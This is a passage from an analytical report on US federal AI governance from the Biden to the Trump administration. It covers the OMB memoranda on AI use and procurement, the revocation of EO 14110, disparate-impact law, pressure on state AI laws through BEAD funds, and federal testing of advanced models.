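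The proposals also differed in scope. NTIA wanted conditions on both grants and contracts, but OMB only encouraged agencies to consider its practices when awarding grants. NTIA's recommendation covered AI "used in connection with" a contract, while OMB excluded AI that a contractor chose to use incidentally while doing the work, as well as common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

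Goodman overstates one requirement in her 2025 article when she writes that the Biden procurement policy required alignment with NIST's framework. OMB referred agencies to the framework for "more specific advice and best practices" in M-24-18's section on managing risk, and encouraged them to draw on it in M-24-10.

It is hard to say whether using procurement to set AI policy would have worked. OMB applied M-24-18 to existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI from December 2024, but to most other AI contracts only if agencies sought bids in late March 2025 or later, after the change of administration. The memorandum's reach would also have depended on how many vendors wanted federal business. A company that sells hiring software only to private employers could have ignored the rules unless its customers asked for similar evidence.

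### What the agenda required of private companies

The strictest rules therefore applied to the government itself. Someone rejected for a federal job through rights-impacting AI could generally expect notice and some form of human review. M-24-10 gave no such protection to someone rejected by a private employer using the same software. That applicant had to rely on existing discrimination law and any state or local rules, and faced the problems of evidence that Goodman and NTIA had described.

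Biden did impose some requirements directly on private companies. He instructed the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In NTIA's terms, these reports were accountability inputs, which gave the government information about a model but did not set a standard it had to meet.

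Biden planned to turn voluntary guidance into binding rules for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The Department of Homeland Security would incorporate NIST's framework into safety guidelines, and agencies with authority over each sector would then take steps to make the guidelines mandatory. His order could only encourage independent regulators to consider doing the same, and no agency could exceed the powers Congress had given it.

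NTIA's proposal for mandatory evaluations faced the same limit. It also needed money, and Goodman told the Center for AI Policy that Congress would ultimately have to fund the government's capacity for testing and evaluation. She also expected that how long the order's measures lasted would depend on the November 2024 election. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and OMB replaced M-24-10 that April.

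## What happened to the agenda after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a list of Biden orders. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), this ended the order but not the measures agencies had already taken under it. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which started a review of those measures and gave OMB 60 days to revise its two AI memoranda. OMB issued the replacements on 3 April, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it.

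The revocation mattered most where Biden had relied on presidential instructions alone. The Commerce Department no longer had orders to collect safety reports from the developers of the most powerful models, and agencies no longer had orders to make NIST's framework binding for critical infrastructure. OMB's rules were harder to eliminate because they were also based on the 2020 and 2022 laws. OMB could rewrite its guidance on federal AI, but those laws still required it to have guidance.

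NTIA's accountability report never had legal force. NTIA had not written it under Biden's order, so it was not clearly subject to the review, unlike NTIA's later report on open models. The accountability report was still on NTIA's website in 2026.

| Document | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Blueprint | It was never binding, so there was nothing to revoke; human review, one of its safeguards, survives in M-25-21 |
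| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | It remains voluntary; OMB dropped the references to it from the procurement memorandum |
| Executive Order 14110 | Trump revoked it |
| NTIA accountability report | NTIA left it on its website |
| M-24-10 (use of AI) | OMB replaced it with M-25-21 |
| M-24-18 (procurement) | OMB replaced it with M-25-22 |

### Did OMB erase the Biden policy?

Three weeks after the new memoranda came out, Goodman wrote that the Trump policy "all but erases" its predecessor. Friedler and Selbst found "a surprising degree of continuity". These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Goodman compared the two administrations' procurement memoranda, while Friedler and Selbst compared their memoranda on AI use. Brookings compared both pairs and considered the continuity more striking than the change.

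The White House said its new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction", according to the administration's summary reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

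Goodman had good evidence for her view of procurement. OMB had removed the terms "equity" and "bias" and the instruction to consider energy use. It had also dropped detailed requirements for generative AI that vendors mark possibly deceptive synthetic content and supply information about training data. OMB promised future "playbooks" in their place. But Goodman found that OMB had strengthened one Biden policy, the effort to stop vendors from locking agencies into proprietary systems.

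The Office of Management and Budget's 2025 procurement memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), requires contracts to "ensure compliance" with the safeguards that M-25-21 sets for high-impact AI. An agency buying a system to screen benefit claims must therefore still test it and assess its effects, following the details in M-25-21. Goodman mentioned the high-impact category and the agencies' right to evaluate systems but gave little weight to either.

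OMB also kept some of the 2024 contract terms almost intact. In independent evaluations, agencies must use data they chose themselves, and the vendor should not have access to it. Vendors must give agencies the access and time needed to complete an evaluation. An agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but it must monitor the work closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. These terms apply to contracts from solicitations issued at the end of September 2025 or later, and to older contracts renewed after that date.

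#### The end of procurement as policy

Goodman's stronger point is that federal testing could raise standards across the market only if other buyers learned the results. M-24-18 had left agencies free to disclose those results, but in M-25-22 OMB protects only their freedom to disclose them "internally". A hospital considering a product may therefore never learn that the product failed a federal test. OMB also dropped the requirement that vendors report serious incidents.

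Brookings thought the rules might still influence private customers indirectly, since vendors rarely keep separate standards for government and business. It also noted that such provisions usually have to be put into federal acquisition regulations or agency rules to bind contractors. A vendor does not have to follow an OMB memorandum until an agency writes the memorandum's terms into the vendor's contract.

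In July 2025 Trump used procurement for a policy aim of his own when he signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order telling agencies to buy only large language models that met his administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Goodman had written in April that the administration showed very little interest in procurement as policy. That was a fair reading of M-25-22, but the July order made it out of date.

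She also predicted that Trump would rescind Biden's separate memorandum on AI in national security. The OMB memoranda are not evidence for or against that prediction, because neither covers AI used as a component of a national security system.

### What agencies still have to do

The safeguards themselves are in the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. OMB merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. It kept most of the structure of the 2024 rules:

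- Every agency has a Chief AI Officer, and most must publish an inventory of their AI uses each year.
- Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it and monitor it afterwards.
- They must complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has to review.
- People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
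- An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the requirements.

Goodman wrote that the Chief AI Officers' duties had shifted from managing risk to speeding up acquisition. OMB told them to promote adoption but still had them oversee compliance with the risk requirements.

Friedler and Selbst offer several reasons for the continuity. Both administrations worked under the same two statutes, and in the second, passed in 2022, Congress told OMB to draw on principles for federal AI that Trump had issued in his first term. Some of the people were also the same, including Lynne Parker, a senior White House science official when OMB issued the new memoranda, who had worked on AI policy under both Trump and Biden. They also argue that any administration needs a document of this kind, because an agency head told only to use AI "responsibly" would not know what to do, and OMB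 could not write separate rules for every use.

OMB also gave agencies more time, replacing the December 2024 deadline with one of 3 April 2026, 365 days after the new memorandum. Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are exempt if the Chief AI Officer approves them, but agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable. Chief AI Officers can waive a requirement on the same grounds as before.

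Frazier (2025), in *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI*, expected the value of the safeguards to depend on how often agencies used these waivers. He worried that pressure to adopt AI quickly could lead agencies to overuse them. He saw a warning sign in a Reuters report that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, had used AI to monitor federal employees' messages for criticism of the president.

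#### Notice and opting out

OMB no longer requires agencies to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them, or to let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions. Friedler and Selbst see this as part of a shift from individual rights towards managing risk across a whole system.

The loss of notice weakens the appeal that OMB kept. If an agency's model flags a benefits claim as fraudulent and the agency rejects the claim, other laws may require the agency to tell the claimant about the rejection and any right to appeal. But M-25-21 does not require the agency to mention the model. The claimant could then appeal without knowing that the main evidence was a software score that might be wrong. Rejected job applicants in the private sector can face the same problem.

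The new memorandum has roughly 9,700 words, down from 14,700, and Friedler and Selbst could not always tell whether the other cuts removed a requirement or only an explanation. In 2024, for example, an agency that could not quantify a system's benefits had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. OMB now asks for a comparison with the agency's existing processes. OMB also removed election systems and a range of education uses from the list of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact, although a system can still qualify under the general definition.

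### Discrimination without intent

In 2024, OMB told agencies to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that decreased equity. In M-25-21, it refers only to unlawful discrimination and violations of civil rights law, so the remaining protection depends on what the government considers unlawful.

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that appears neutral but disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. About three weeks after OMB issued the memoranda, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declared that disparate-impact liability "violates our Constitution" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it.

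Friedler and Selbst consider disparate impact much the more important of the two for algorithms. For example, a federal agency might screen job applications with a tool that passes 30% of men and 15% of women. The developer did not intend to exclude women, and the tool is not given applicants' sex, but it penalises gaps in employment, which are more common among women. Under a disparate-impact test, the agency would have to justify that penalty by the needs of the job. An official who accepted the president's view could record the gap between men's and women's pass rates, find no unlawful discrimination and leave the tool unchanged.

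The order did not change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so applicants can still sue on that basis. Friedler and Selbst call the president's position an incorrect statement of current law. But without help from federal enforcers, applicants who sue have to gather the evidence themselves, which NTIA had found was already one of their biggest difficulties.

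### NTIA and the state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump gave NTIA a role in discouraging states from regulating AI, after Congress had declined to stop them itself. The Senate voted on 1 July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation from a budget bill (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). An attempt to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill failed in early December, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December.

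Trump directed the Commerce Secretary to publish an evaluation of state AI laws within 90 days, identifying those that were "onerous" and conflicted with his policy of minimal regulation. The Secretary had the same 90 days to issue a notice, through the head of NTIA, on the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program. This $42 billion NTIA program pays states to extend internet service to places that lack it. States with "onerous" AI laws were to lose access, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks.

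Some of the state laws at risk resemble what NTIA had proposed in 2024. The only example Trump named was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to produce false results. The Commerce Department also had to identify laws that might violate the Constitution by compelling developers or deployers to disclose information. NTIA had recommended that both groups disclose more. Goodman, speaking for herself, had wanted states to define AI harms and let people sue over them.

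Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which could advance NTIA's recommendation for standard disclosures. But the national standard would override conflicting state laws, so a weak one could leave the public with less information than before.

#### What NTIA had done by late 2026

The 90 days ended on 11 March 2026. In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had published neither its evaluation of state laws nor the BEAD notice. The Justice Department had met its own deadline by setting up a task force in January to challenge state AI laws in court.

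At a House hearing on 30 June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer" on about $20 billion in delayed BEAD funds, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On 3 September NTIA announced a new round of applications to connect homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) put the unspent money at roughly $21 billion and reported that NTIA had left other uses to "subsequent guidance". Trump wanted to deny states with onerous AI laws the money for those other uses.

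The next day NTIA said more guidance on BEAD non-deployment funds was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting at the end of the month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). California accepted its BEAD money in the autumn but disputed the federal conditions. The state laws it wanted to keep enforcing were telecommunications laws on net neutrality and the duty of some phone companies to serve all customers (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

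The delay may have put pressure on states anyway, because a legislature considering an AI bill could not know how much broadband money, if any, the state would lose by passing it. That uncertainty could discourage legislation even if NTIA never withheld any funds.

The administration had not supplied a detailed federal alternative either. It released a national policy framework in March 2026, but law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) noted that it contained no enforceable technical standard for meeting its child safety obligations. The firm expected that, without such a standard, lawsuits would depend on evidence of what a company's AI systems had done. That would make good records more valuable, as NTIA had argued, but courts would have to decide case by case which safeguards were reasonable.

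### Federal testing of advanced models

The government did expand its testing of AI models for national security risks. The AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, had tested advanced models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its evaluations were to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 the center announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

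Trump went further in June 2026 with an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. He denied imposing any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of a new model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reported an analysis that the result was a licensing system in practice.

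The Commerce Department went beyond NTIA's recommendations in one respect by showing that it could take a model off the market. NTIA had worried that companies could disclose information and undergo evaluation without facing any consequences, but it had been cautious about licensing even for the most capable models.

But the testing serves a different purpose from the independent evaluations NTIA proposed. NTIA wanted outside evaluators to examine systems that posed a high risk to people's rights or safety, including ordinary software used in sensitive settings. It also wanted a public registry showing what auditors had examined. The 2026 framework covers a few leading models, and a job applicant could not use it to find out whether a hiring tool was fair. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

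Three proposals in Congress would give federal oversight of advanced AI a firmer legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December 2026.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to ideas in Goodman's work. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, similar to the bank supervision she had suggested as a model for the largest proprietary systems. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, whereas she had preferred to put most liability on deployers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which Goodman thought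 few AI systems needed. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would lack the legal limits on risk that NTIA had thought evaluators needed.
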